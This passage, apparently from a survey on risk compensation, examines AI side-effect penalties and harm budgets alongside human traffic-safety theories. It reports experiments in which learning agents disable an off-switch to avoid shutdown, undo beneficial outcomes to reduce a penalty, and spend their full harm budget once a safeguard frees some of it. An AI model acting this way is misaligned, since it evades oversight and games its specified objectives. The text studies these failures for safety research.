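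Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, passed the box world but failed in a world where the robot can disable an off-switch to keep the episode from ending before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the robot disabled the switch, because penalizing only losses doesn't discourage it from staying on. So none of the penalties that used the inaction baseline passed every test.

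In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, meaning the robot took the customer's dish. Every penalty scored close to 1 with the other two baselines. With unreachability, the robot left the dish alone even under the starting-state baseline, but only because it could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the robot's choices.

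### The Offset world

Turner and colleagues included a version of the vase world, which they called Offset, in their set of five test worlds. The robot earns 1 for saving a vase that would otherwise disappear when the vase reaches a wall. If the robot then puts the vase back on the belt, the performance score drops by 2, from 1 to −1. In the other four worlds, the robot might push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

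They ran an ablation, changing one part of their method at a time to see which parts mattered. The full method used attainable utility with 30 random auxiliary goals, a penalty weight of 0.67, the stepwise baseline and rollouts. Most of the agents were planners, which had a perfect model of the world and searched nine steps ahead for the best course of action. The agent without a penalty and the one without rollouts used Q-learning instead.

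| Agent | Baseline | Offset world | Worlds passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stepwise inaction | Keeps the vase safe | 5 |
| Counting losses only | Stepwise inaction | Keeps the vase safe | 4 |
| Without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Keeps the vase safe | 4 |
| Starting-state version | Starting state | Keeps the vase safe | 3 |
| Inaction version | Inaction | Puts the vase back | 4 |
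| Relative reachability | Inaction | Puts the vase back | 3 |
| No penalty | None | Keeps the vase safe | 2 |

Turner and colleagues reported passes and failures instead of averages because, at suitable settings, each agent either behaved well in a world or did not. Rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts included the relevant event.

The most informative comparison is between the full method and the inaction version, which differ only in their baseline. Their results differ in only one of the five worlds, Offset, which makes this very clean evidence on the cause of undoing. The result also agrees with the earlier experiment, although one team used a trial-and-error learner and the other used planners. The two tests are not fully independent, because Turner and colleagues took the vase problem from Krakovna and colleagues. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking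 by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the ablation with the same outcome for Offset.

We can roughly calculate the offset fraction from these results. The agent with no penalty caused harm in three of the five worlds. The inaction version prevented all three harms but caused a new one by putting the vase back, so it reduced the number of harms by two, where its designers could have expected three. Its offset fraction is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, and the full method's is 0. The 0.33 depends on the mix of worlds. Turner and colleagues chose the five worlds to illustrate five different faults, and a set with more vases on belts would have given a higher figure.

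### What the small worlds leave open

Both experiments show that an optimizer undoes its own work when it can and doing so improves its score. They don't show how often a learner would be in that position. Krakovna and colleagues designed the vase world to create this incentive, and a robot doing ordinary household jobs might rarely encounter a similar one.

The worlds also made undoing unusually easy. The inaction penalties used a perfect model of what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so the penalty for each departure from that outcome was exact. With only a rough forecast, the penalty would be noisier, and returning to the forecast outcome might not reliably reduce it. The robot could also restore the default outcome completely within a few moves. An assistant that has sent an email can't undo its effects so easily, although a second email might cancel some of them.

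Another difference is that the Q-learner repeated the same 20-step problem thousands of times, which gave it many chances to find the trick by chance. This difference offers less protection than the others, because the planners could find the same trick by searching ahead.

### Later tests in larger worlds

Researchers have since tested impact penalties in larger worlds and with neural networks. Those tests measured whether a penalty reduces damage, but none gave the learner a clear opportunity to gain from undoing.

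The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to the inaction baseline because of the open-door problem. It reused the sushi and box worlds but did not retest undoing with the vase, which stood on the floor in the robot's path, with no belt to return it to. The paper did show that a penalty can become less reliable when a neural network has to estimate it. In the box world, the exact method caused no side effects, while the neural version caused an average of 0.22 per episode. The exact method ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where the neural version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for a learner that had no penalty.

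*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a much richer world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one careless move can set off a long chain of changes. The learner builds or removes certain patterns, and its safety score depends on how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task. Wainwright and Eckersley noted that an inaction baseline may give learners a reason to offset their positive actions. But their reward makes offsetting less likely to benefit the learner, which earns three points for each living cell it adds in a target area and loses points if the pattern is later disrupted. A SafeLife learner would therefore have to give up some of its reward to undo its work, whereas the robot in the vase world kept its 50 points after putting the vase back.

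Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility to SafeLife, which has billions of possible states instead of dozens. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and compared the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects fell to 27.8% of the unpenalized level in the easiest pattern-building task and to 63% in a more crowded version. In a version where new cells kept appearing at random, they fell to 39%, and the learner earned 11% more reward. In a task that involved removing cells, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

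They also tested a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. This worked well against side effects in static surroundings, but when cells appeared at random, the learner usually wandered about and earned nothing. They did not test a version with the inaction baseline, which would have shown whether undoing persists in a larger world. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to new tasks.

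Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a neural-network learner in small grids based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. With nobody in the vat, adding a penalty with a stepwise baseline raised the share of vats left intact from 0.038 to 0.995. With a person trapped inside, the same penalty cut the rescue rate from 0.987 to 0.003, because the unpenalized learner had freed people only by smashing through vats on its way to the goal. A further reward for helping others brought the rescue rate back to 0.998. Nobody can mend a smashed vat in these worlds, so the experiments could not show whether the learner would undo its effects.

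Researchers have also begun to use related penalties with language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares each action an agent might take with a cautious default available at the same moment. This substantially reduced ethical violations in a set of text games. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that harm an absent team reduced the rate of such harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and agents granted 70.5% of favours, down from 77.5%. That penalty targets a harm the researchers had already identified, not distance from a baseline, so it doesn't create the motive found in the vase world.

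As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of undoing in a larger world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, still cites papers from 2017 to 2020 for research on side effects. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when evaluating finished systems, not during training. A direct test would need a penalty with an inaction baseline, a task whose result the learner can reverse, and a reward that the learner keeps after reversing it.

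## Learners trained under a budget of permitted harm

With a harm budget, the designer limits how much harm the learner may cause, and the training procedure searches for a penalty that keeps the learner within that limit. This differs from an impact penalty, where the designer sets the size of the penalty and the amount of damage depends on how the learner responds. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a budget on expected cost as the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning research.

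The worry with these budgets is risk compensation. If something reduces how much of the budget each harmful act uses, the learner has budget left over and can use it for more harmful acts. Undoing is not much of a worry, because no action can add to the budget. A learner that has hit a vase gets nothing back by standing it up again.

### The constrained problem

Researchers call the standard mathematical description of a learner's states, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action in each state, and a limit d on the total. The learner's problem is then to

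maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward in an episode under policy π, and C(π) is the expected total cost. "Expected" means averaged over many episodes, so a single episode may go over the limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that limits on harm be the standard way to state safety requirements. They argued that a designer who uses a fixed penalty cannot work out before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. With a limit, the designer specifies that level directly.

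### How the price moves

The usual training method gives the learner its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a price on harm. After each batch of episodes, the method updates the price:

λ becomes max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost measured in the latest batch, and η (eta) sets how quickly λ adjusts. Researchers call these Lagrangian methods because λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

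Suppose the limit on harm is 25 and the step size η is 0.1. If the learner's harm is 35, the penalty per unit of harm rises by 1. It rises again after every batch in which harm is still above 25, and the learner gradually gives up the harmful acts that earn too little reward to outweigh the penalty. If harm drops to 15, the penalty rate falls by 1 per batch, and some of those acts become worthwhile again. The rate stops changing only when harm is exactly 25, or when the rate is zero and harm is below 25.

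A thermostat that controls an air conditioner works the same way. It cools the room when the temperature is above the setting and lets the sun warm it when the temperature is below. The room settles at the setting on a hot day, even if the machine could make it colder, and stays below the setting on a cold day, when the air conditioner stays off. The learner's pursuit of reward acts like the sun. If harm helps the learner earn reward, the amount of harm rises to the limit. It does not stay at zero, because the penalty on harm keeps falling there.

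Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made this comparison formal by showing that the update rule is a form of integral control, a standard engineering technique, with the cost limit as the "setpoint" that the system should maintain. This clearly resembles risk homeostasis in people, except that the target is known to exist because the designer sets it.

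A short calculation shows how firmly the rule holds the ceiling. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − d), since the floor at zero can only push the price up. Adding together K updates gives

average of (C − d) ≤ (final λ − starting λ) ÷ (ηK)

If η is 0.1 and the penalty weight rises from 0 to 10 over 1,000 updates, average measured harm has exceeded the limit by at most 0.1. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this result and also proves that, at any resting point, the penalty weight is above zero only if measured harm equals the limit. The guarantee only bounds how far measured harm can exceed the limit. Whether measured harm rises to the limit depends on what the learner gains from harm and whether it is skilled enough to obtain that gain.

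The average can also hide large swings in harm. The penalty weight is a running total of past excesses, so it peaks just as the harm falls back to the limit, and then pushes the harm below it. Stooke and colleagues found such oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the robot tasks they tried. They reduced the swings by adding one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the harm is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists oscillations and frequent violations among the faults of both the original rule and the improved one. Bista warns against mistaking a method of this kind for a hard safety filter.

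### Fifty shortcuts instead of twenty-five

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels across a workshop and can save time by cutting through marked hazard zones. Each shortcut counts as 1 toward a harm limit of 25. The robot takes its most valuable shortcuts first. The first is worth nearly 10 in reward, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before, so the 25th is worth 7.5 and the 50th 5.

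The penalty per shortcut settles at 7.5, which makes the 25th shortcut only just worth taking, so the robot takes 25 shortcuts and does 25 units of harm.

An engineer now fits the robot with a padded guard that halves the measured cost of a shortcut. At the old price, the robot loses 3.75 in reward per shortcut and takes 62. The measured cost is then 31, which is over the limit, so the price rises until it settles at 10. At that price, the robot loses 5 per shortcut and takes 50. The measured cost is 50 × 0.5, or 25, the same as before the guard.

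If the robot had gone on taking 25 shortcuts, the guard would have cut the measured harm from 25 to 12.5. The expected benefit was therefore 12.5 and the realised benefit is zero:

offset fraction = 1 − (0 ÷ 12.5) = 1

Suppose each shortcut also startles a worker, which the cost does not include. The guard does not prevent this, and the number of startled workers rises from 25 to 50.

In this example, a fixed penalty would have done worse than the budget. With the penalty fixed at 7.5, the robot would have taken 62 shortcuts, with a measured harm of 31 and an offset fraction of about 1.5. But if the value of further shortcuts fell somewhat faster, a fixed penalty would preserve part of the guard's benefit, while the budget would still preserve none. A budget makes the offset fraction more predictable, at 1, but not always larger.

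The result holds only if the limit binds, meaning the robot would exceed it if harm carried no penalty. If only 20 shortcuts were worth taking, the penalty would be zero and the robot would take 20 both before and after the guard was added. Measured harm would fall from 20 to 10, with no offsetting. Further shortcuts must also be useful. If the workshop had only 40 useful ones, the robot would take all 40 with the guard, measured harm would be 20, and the offset fraction would be 0.6. Training must also continue after the guard is added, because a robot with a fixed policy can't respond to the penalty.

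### Final costs in the benchmarks

If the thermostat account is right, learners should end training close to their harm limits in tasks where causing more harm earns more reward. Researchers routinely report the final level of harm, so this is easy to check.

The early results mainly show that the limit holds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. With two Lagrangian methods, the average excess over the limit was about 2% to 3% of the excess without any constraint. It was 59% with another method, which calculates its penalty from scratch at each update. These figures count only unsafe steps above the limit, so they don't measure how much of the budget went unused.

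*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor, reports final costs as multiples of the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which applies the price rule to a popular training algorithm called PPO, finished at 0.94 with an ant-like robot that walks to goals and at about 1.3 in two tasks with a simpler robot. It finished at 0.03 with a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, but it also earned only 1% of the unconstrained reward there, so the cost was probably low because the robot could barely walk.

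*CRAX* offers the best current evidence. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps and usually with ten repetitions. They set the cost limit at 25 throughout. The table shows average final costs at the easiest level for PPO with no constraint, PPO-Lagrangian, and FOCOPS. Like PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS adjusts a penalty weight, but it restricts how far each update can move the policy.

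| Task | No constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 100.4 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 84.8 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Push a block to a goal | 227.7 | 17.6 | 24.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 45.0 | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| Walk under a speed limit | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| Walk with some feet raised | 59.5 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 20.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
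| Walk along a path with hazards | 15.0 | 16.6 | 6.2 |

In the first four tasks, where the difficulty lies in avoiding hazards rather than in moving, costs mostly finished near 25. Across all three levels of those tasks, FOCOPS finished within 2 points of the limit in 11 of 12 cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 8 of 12. In the four walking tasks, neither method finished within 2 points of the limit at any level.

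In the last two rows, even the unconstrained learner stayed under 25, so the limit did not bind and does not explain the low figures. The limit should have bound in most of the other walking cases. The most likely explanation for the low figures there is that the robots had not learned to walk well enough to gain reward by causing harm. On the speed-limit task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 228, against 5,376 without a constraint. Tomilin and colleagues also tried training a policy with no constraint and adding the limit afterward. On the hardest version of the path task, these learners made better use of the budget than ones trained under the limit from the start, which had been overly cautious. If this holds more widely, unspent budget is a sign of poor learning and will shrink as learners improve.

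Two further experiments support the thermostat account more directly. In the first, Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35, and PPO-Lagrangian adapted reliably to the new limit. In the second, they varied the training settings one at a time. On the block-pushing task, one change raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, while its measured harm went from 24.6 to 24.9. The learner became far better at the task without causing less harm, which is about the closest parallel in these benchmarks to the padded guard.

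The same pattern appears in *HASARD*, in which Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained learners on tasks built from the video game *Doom*, with budgets that varied by task. With the improved price rule of Stooke and colleagues, final costs at the easiest level were 49.8 and 50.5 in two tasks and between 4.9 and 5.3 in three others, where unconstrained costs ranged from 14 to 173. In a task about collecting health items, they also mapped where the learner went during training. The learner first took risks for high reward, then hardly moved while it brought its cost under the limit, and then moved more widely again to earn more within the budget.

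Other runs missed the limit altogether:

- In *CRAX*, a method called PPOSauté, which shows the learner its remaining budget and does not adjust a price, finished at 94 on the easiest goal task. It did little better there than no constraint at all.
- A Lagrangian method built on a different algorithm, SAC, finished at 5.4 on that task and at 0.4 on a speed-limit task. It earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both.
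- *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a limit of only 0.5 on six small problems, and PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge on any of them.

The price rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will use its full harm budget. But competent learners usually used nearly all of it when causing harm increased their reward.

### Whether spending the budget is a fault

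A designer might reply that nothing has gone wrong, because the robot's cost is 25, which is the limit, and it now delivers more parcels. This reply relies on an argument by Ray and colleagues that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer", and that the limit marks this point. If that is true, a guard that lets the robot work faster at the same level of safety is a good guard, and an offset fraction of 1 is not a problem.

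The reply is sound when the limit is a level of harm that people find acceptable, but the benchmark limits were chosen differently. Tomilin and colleagues set the budgets in *HASARD* by experiment, to make the tasks substantially challenging while leaving some margin for error. In *CRAX* the limit is 25 whether the cost counts collisions or feet on the floor, and whether an episode lasts 200 steps or 2,000. Such limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a company that likewise based its limit on the best its robots could manage that year would be wrong to treat it as a saturation point. The company would presumably want a new guard to reduce harm, and the price rule would prevent that until someone lowered the limit.

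The reply also fails when the cost leaves something out, as with the startled workers. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe learner, and that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want. The speed-limit task in *CRAX* is a mild example. By default, a step just over the speed limit incurs the same cost as a step far over it, so a robot allowed 25 such steps has no reason to stay close to the limit during them.

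A constraint can also lower the average cost while making the worst episodes worse. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car driving to goals had an average cost of 13.7 with the improved price rule and 19.9 with no constraint. But the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with the rule and at least 68 without a constraint.

The same issue arises with language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The method then maximizes helpfulness while using an adjustable penalty to keep expected harm at or below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, though they don't help the users who receive the harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024)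 calls this offsetting "safety compensation" and found that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training, compared with only a few when the constraint applied to each answer separately.

A designer who wants no harm can set the limit to zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) does for the methods it compares. Measured harm can then never be below the limit, so the penalty per unit of harm can never fall, and there is no budget for a guard to free up.

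## Theories of why protected people take more risk

The designer of a learner trained under a harm budget sets its target level of harm, but nobody sets one for a driver who fastens a seat belt. Theories of risk compensation in people therefore have to explain why the driver would take more risk and how much more. Most predict some increase, but they differ on its size.

### The price of speed

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman proposed a model in which drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. As Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, driving more intensely raises the driver's chance of death. A safety device lowers that chance at every level of intensity, so drivers give up less safety by speeding, and the model assumes that they respond by driving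 faster.

Suppose a driver has a 10-in-a-million chance of dying on a certain journey, and a seat belt would cut this to 6 if they drove as before. The model predicts that they will drive a little harder and end up above 6, but not whether they will end up at 7, 10 or 12. A driver who compensates for the belt is therefore in more danger than an engineer would calculate by assuming unchanged driving, but may still be safer than without the belt.

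To calculate the offset, we also need to know how strongly drivers respond to a change in the harm they expect from each crash. Let k be that harm for one driver, and x the number of crashes the driver expects in a year. Suppose the driver accepts a rise of ε% in x for each 1% fall in k. Expected harm per year is k × x, so for small changes, each 1% fall in k reduces it by about (1 − ε)% instead of 1%, and the offset fraction is about ε.

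Theory alone can't determine the value of ε. Peltzman's analysis of American road deaths suggested that riskier driving had offset the whole safety gain, but later researchers have disputed that estimate. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman says that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response. There is some reason to expect a small response to seat belts, because a belt reduces injuries but not the cost of a wrecked car or the chance of a fine. The driver's total loss from a crash therefore falls by a smaller proportion than the risk of death.

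Evans doubts that drivers make this kind of trade. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he describes people leaving work who wait for a slow elevator and amble to their cars, and finds it implausible that they then trade risk of death for a few seconds. He also cites a survey in Kuwait one August, in which 30% of car occupants were driving around only to keep cool in the air conditioning. These examples count against models in which drivers only want to save time, but less against Peltzman's, because his concept of driving intensity includes enjoyment and inattention. Orr, another economist, later widened the concept to include driving while tired or drunk, going out in bad weather and letting teenagers drive.

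### How many extra crashes would cancel a belt

A lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of fatal injury by 45% for people in the front seats of cars and by 60% in light trucks, according to *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. The agency has used roughly these estimates since the 1980s, with a correction for people who wrongly report that they wore a belt, because false reports from people with little or no injury make belts look more protective than they are.

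If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by a share e, and crashes then rise by a share g, the occupant's overall risk of death is

(1 − e) × (1 + g)

times what it was before. The gain disappears when this equals 1, which happens when g = e ÷ (1 − e). For a car, that is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, so crashes would have to rise by about 82%. For a light truck they would have to rise by 150%. With a smaller rise,

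offset fraction = g × (1 − e) ÷ e

A 10% rise in crashes therefore removes about 12% of the gain for people in cars and about 7% for people in light trucks. The more protective a device is, the more extra risk its users must take to cancel their own benefit.

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths rise by the same percentage as the crashes that cause them. Suppose 1,000 unbelted car occupants and 200 pedestrians die each year, and then every occupant starts to wear a belt. If nobody drove differently, 450 fewer people would die each year. The table shows what happens if occupant crashes and pedestrian crashes rise by the same percentage.

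| Rise in crashes | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Offset fraction, occupants only | Offset fraction, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 605 | 220 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 880 | 320 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 82% | 1,000 | 364 | 1 | 1.36 |

With pedestrians included, a 60% rise in crashes would cancel the benefit. Even a much smaller rise would shift some of the deaths from drivers, who chose their speed, to pedestrians, who had no say in it. The calculation assumes that the extra crashes are no deadlier than the old ones. If drivers crash more because they are going faster, each crash will also tend to be deadlier, and a smaller rise would cancel the benefit.

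*Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* objects that Peltzman is inconsistent here, because he neglects how pedestrians would respond. If drivers take less care when they are in less danger, pedestrians should take more care when they are in more danger. The objection is sound about deaths, but a pedestrian who has to walk to a safer crossing because of the driver's belt is still worse off.

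### Evans's feedback parameter

Evans puts results like these on a single scale with the equation

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

where f is the feedback parameter, or the offset fraction with its sign reversed. The 12% loss in the belt example therefore corresponds to an f of −0.12.

Evans judges that f lies between −0.1 and 0.2 for laws that make people wear belts, which means an offset fraction of at most 0.1. By the formula above, even an offset of 0.1 would require crashes to rise by about 8%. A positive f would mean belted drivers became more careful, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds them they could crash.

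Drivers respond much more to some other changes. In a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman on private roads, drivers waiting at a junction judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three-quarters of the added margin, an offset fraction of 0.74.

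Evans's explanation is that drivers can feel a change in acceleration, braking or grip every time they drive, whereas a belt matters only in a crash, which most of them never expect to have. He compares this with a common view in criminology that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. He argues that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death.

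John Adams, a geographer at University College London, disagrees in *Risky Business* (1999). He points out that trapeze artists with nets and climbers with ropes attempt things they would not otherwise try, although nets and ropes only make a fall less harmful. In support, he also cites Evans's own remark that drivers would take more care if their cars contained explosives set to go off on impact. Evans replies that the explosives would make death a real possibility rather than a distant abstraction. Both could be right if people respond to the severity of accidents they can easily imagine having, since a trapeze artist can imagine a fall much more easily than a commuter can imagine a fatal crash.

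People may also overestimate how much a safeguard protects them, which would explain how it can make them less safe. In Klebelsberg's 1982 model, which Vrolix summarises, safety falls when people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety. Evans gives the example of a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. Evans suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. However, the study compared different crossings rather than the same ones before and after painting.

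### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went much further than Peltzman and claimed that in the long run people give up all the added safety. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), a reference article on the theory, describes the mechanism. Drivers have a target level of accident risk, which they accept in return for the benefits of driving. They keep comparing this target with the risk they perceive. If the roads seem safer than the target, they drive faster or more often, and if the roads seem more dangerous, they take more care. Their combined driving produces the year's accidents. Drivers learn of these after a delay and revise their view of how dangerous the roads are, which changes how they drive the following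 year.

The article compares this loop with a house thermostat, which may let the temperature swing but keeps its average the same. Drivers may likewise misjudge a new safety device at first, so the accident rate will move for a while, but it will return to its earlier level as they learn. The article also gives the example of a cigarette half as deadly as the usual kind. Smokers who want to be healthy exactly as much as before will smoke twice as many.

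Wilde's favourite real-world example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, although one might have expected more collisions, and returned to earlier levels within about a year. On Wilde's account, drivers overestimated the danger, took great care, and relaxed as they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. This is good evidence that people respond to danger they can perceive, but not that they have a fixed target level of risk. Peltzman's model also predicts that drivers will slow down when speed seems more dangerous and speed up again when it doesn't.

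If only the target matters, as the theory holds, better roads and cars cannot lower the accident rate for long, but rewards and penalties can, because they change what people gain or lose by taking risks. Wilde cites incentive schemes at two American mines, which researchers followed for 11 and 12 years. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and about 2% at the other. Workers may have hidden some minor injuries to keep their bonuses, which the encyclopaedia article concedes can happen. The results suggest that safety incentives work, but they don't show that the miners would have cancelled the benefit of a better helmet by taking more risks.

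Adams's version, the "risk thermostat", applies to individuals as well as populations. Everyone has some propensity to take risks, which varies from person to person and grows with the rewards. People weigh this propensity against the danger they perceive, which depends on the accidents they have had or heard about. Nobody's propensity is zero, because even staying in bed involves some risk.

Adams also gives more attention to how one person's adjustment affects others. A truck driver and a cyclist each adjust to the other, but the truck can do far more damage. The weaker party may adjust by giving something up. In 1999 Adams estimated that traffic in Britain killed about a third as many children as in 1922, when there were hardly any cars and the speed limit was 20 miles an hour. He thought the number had fallen because parents considered the streets so dangerous that they no longer let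 their children out, not because the streets had become three times safer. A low accident rate can therefore mean either that a street is safe or that people are too frightened to use it.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Adams (1988), though sympathetic to risk homeostasis, called it "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, because researchers cannot measure a target level of risk and have no index that covers every kind of accident loss. Inferring the target from the accident rate would reduce the theory to the claim that the accident rate equals itself.

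An unmeasured target also lets a defender of the theory explain any result. If deaths stay level after a new law, the defender can say that drivers returned to their target, and if deaths fall and stay down, that the target fell too. Hoyes and colleagues found in a driving simulation that people overcompensated for a change in risk on certain behaviours. They counted this as support for the theory, although homeostasis means a return to the same level, not a move past it. A defender could say that other behaviours made up the difference, but that would be hard to check. Evans complained that under criticism the theory had become "a moving nebulous target claiming everything and nothing".

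The theory does poorly when critics hold it to a definite prediction. According to the encyclopaedia article, people keep their risk per hour on the road constant. But *Risk and Culture* (Adams, 2016) reports that British road deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 96% between 1950 and 2012. Average speeds would have had to rise 25-fold over that period to keep the risk per hour constant.

Wilde replied to such evidence that accidents per kilometre had fallen greatly during the twentieth century, but accidents per head of population had not shown a downward trend, at least after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when people accept less risk. He took this to mean that people used the safer roads to travel further. That is a real form of compensation, and a researcher who counted only deaths per kilometre would miss it. But this reply replaces risk per hour on the road with risk per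 person per year, and it doesn't fit the later British record. Adams notes that road deaths in Britain fell as traffic grew, and since the population also grew, deaths per head must have fallen too.

Defenders of homeostasis have to argue that the target level of risk fell. Adams leans this way and suggests that much of the improvement came from a change in people's attitudes. He observes that the Central African Republic has over 3,000 times as many road deaths per vehicle as Norway, despite having a full set of road-safety laws and modern imported vehicles. The comparison shows that laws and vehicles are not enough by themselves, but it is weak evidence about attitudes to risk because the two countries differ in many other ways, such as how quickly an injured person reaches a hospital.

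In the published debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), Robertson and Pless argue against Wilde's theory. They point out that deaths of American car occupants per distance travelled fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and they attribute 90% of the fall to changes in vehicles. If that is even roughly right, engineers made driving safer for decades without needing to change the level of risk drivers aimed for. Robertson and Pless also argue that drivers who aimed for constant risk would stop wearing seat belts once their cars had air bags, but drivers have kept wearing them.

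The same critics doubt that people can track their risk well enough to hold it constant. Serious crashes are too rare for a driver to learn from them, and the popularity of lotteries and casinos suggests that the public understands probability poorly. This is also a problem for Peltzman's model, though a less serious one. Drivers can't respond to speeding becoming less dangerous without some idea of how dangerous it is, and after a new safety law they first have to learn what the required device does. They may respond slowly, or far too much or too little. Their response may also differ between risky behaviors, such as speeding and following too closely, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

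These objections are enough to reject the claim that people always return to the same level of risk, but they are consistent with Peltzman's weaker claim that people give up some of the added safety.

### Moral hazard

Adams equates risk compensation with what insurers call moral hazard, as when people with contents insurance take less care to lock up. The two overlap, but economists use "moral hazard" more narrowly. Vrolix explains that it arises when one party to a transaction can shift costs onto the other and has a reason to do so. In insurance, this happens because the insurer cannot observe how much care the customer takes. If it could, it could charge careless customers more, which would restore their reason to take care.

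A belted driver who speeds up bears much of the added risk themselves and would make the same choice if everybody could see it. The rest of the risk falls on pedestrians, which looks more like moral hazard, but pedestrians have no contract with the driver and can't charge a higher premium. Better monitoring by an insurer could therefore solve a problem of moral hazard without reducing risk compensation.

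Economists also use the term "moral hazard" for what people do after an accident, such as claiming for damage they would otherwise have paid for themselves. This raises the insurer's costs without making anyone less safe, so a rise in claims after people buy more insurance doesn't by itself show that they are driving worse.

### Hedlund's four conditions

People respond strongly to some safeguards and hardly at all to others, so a more useful theory would predict which ones they respond to. In his 2000 lecture, Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix describes in detail.

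People must notice a safety measure before they take more risk in response to it. Drivers notice better brakes or studded tyres almost immediately. The measure must also affect them, either by changing the physical task, as better brakes do, or by making them feel safer. They need a motive to change, because a driver who is content with their present speed has no reason to use the extra safety to go faster. Finally, they must be free to change. Drivers usually are, since the police enforce most traffic laws loosely, but a factory worker whose machine runs at a fixed speed may not be.

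Hedlund based these conditions on personal judgement and a survey of the history and theory of risk compensation and the published evidence for and against it. They are an expert's summary of other people's studies, many of them about roads, and do not come from an experiment that varied each condition in turn. In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau similarly distinguishes motive from opportunity, arguing that people need a motive to adapt but that a motive alone is not enough.

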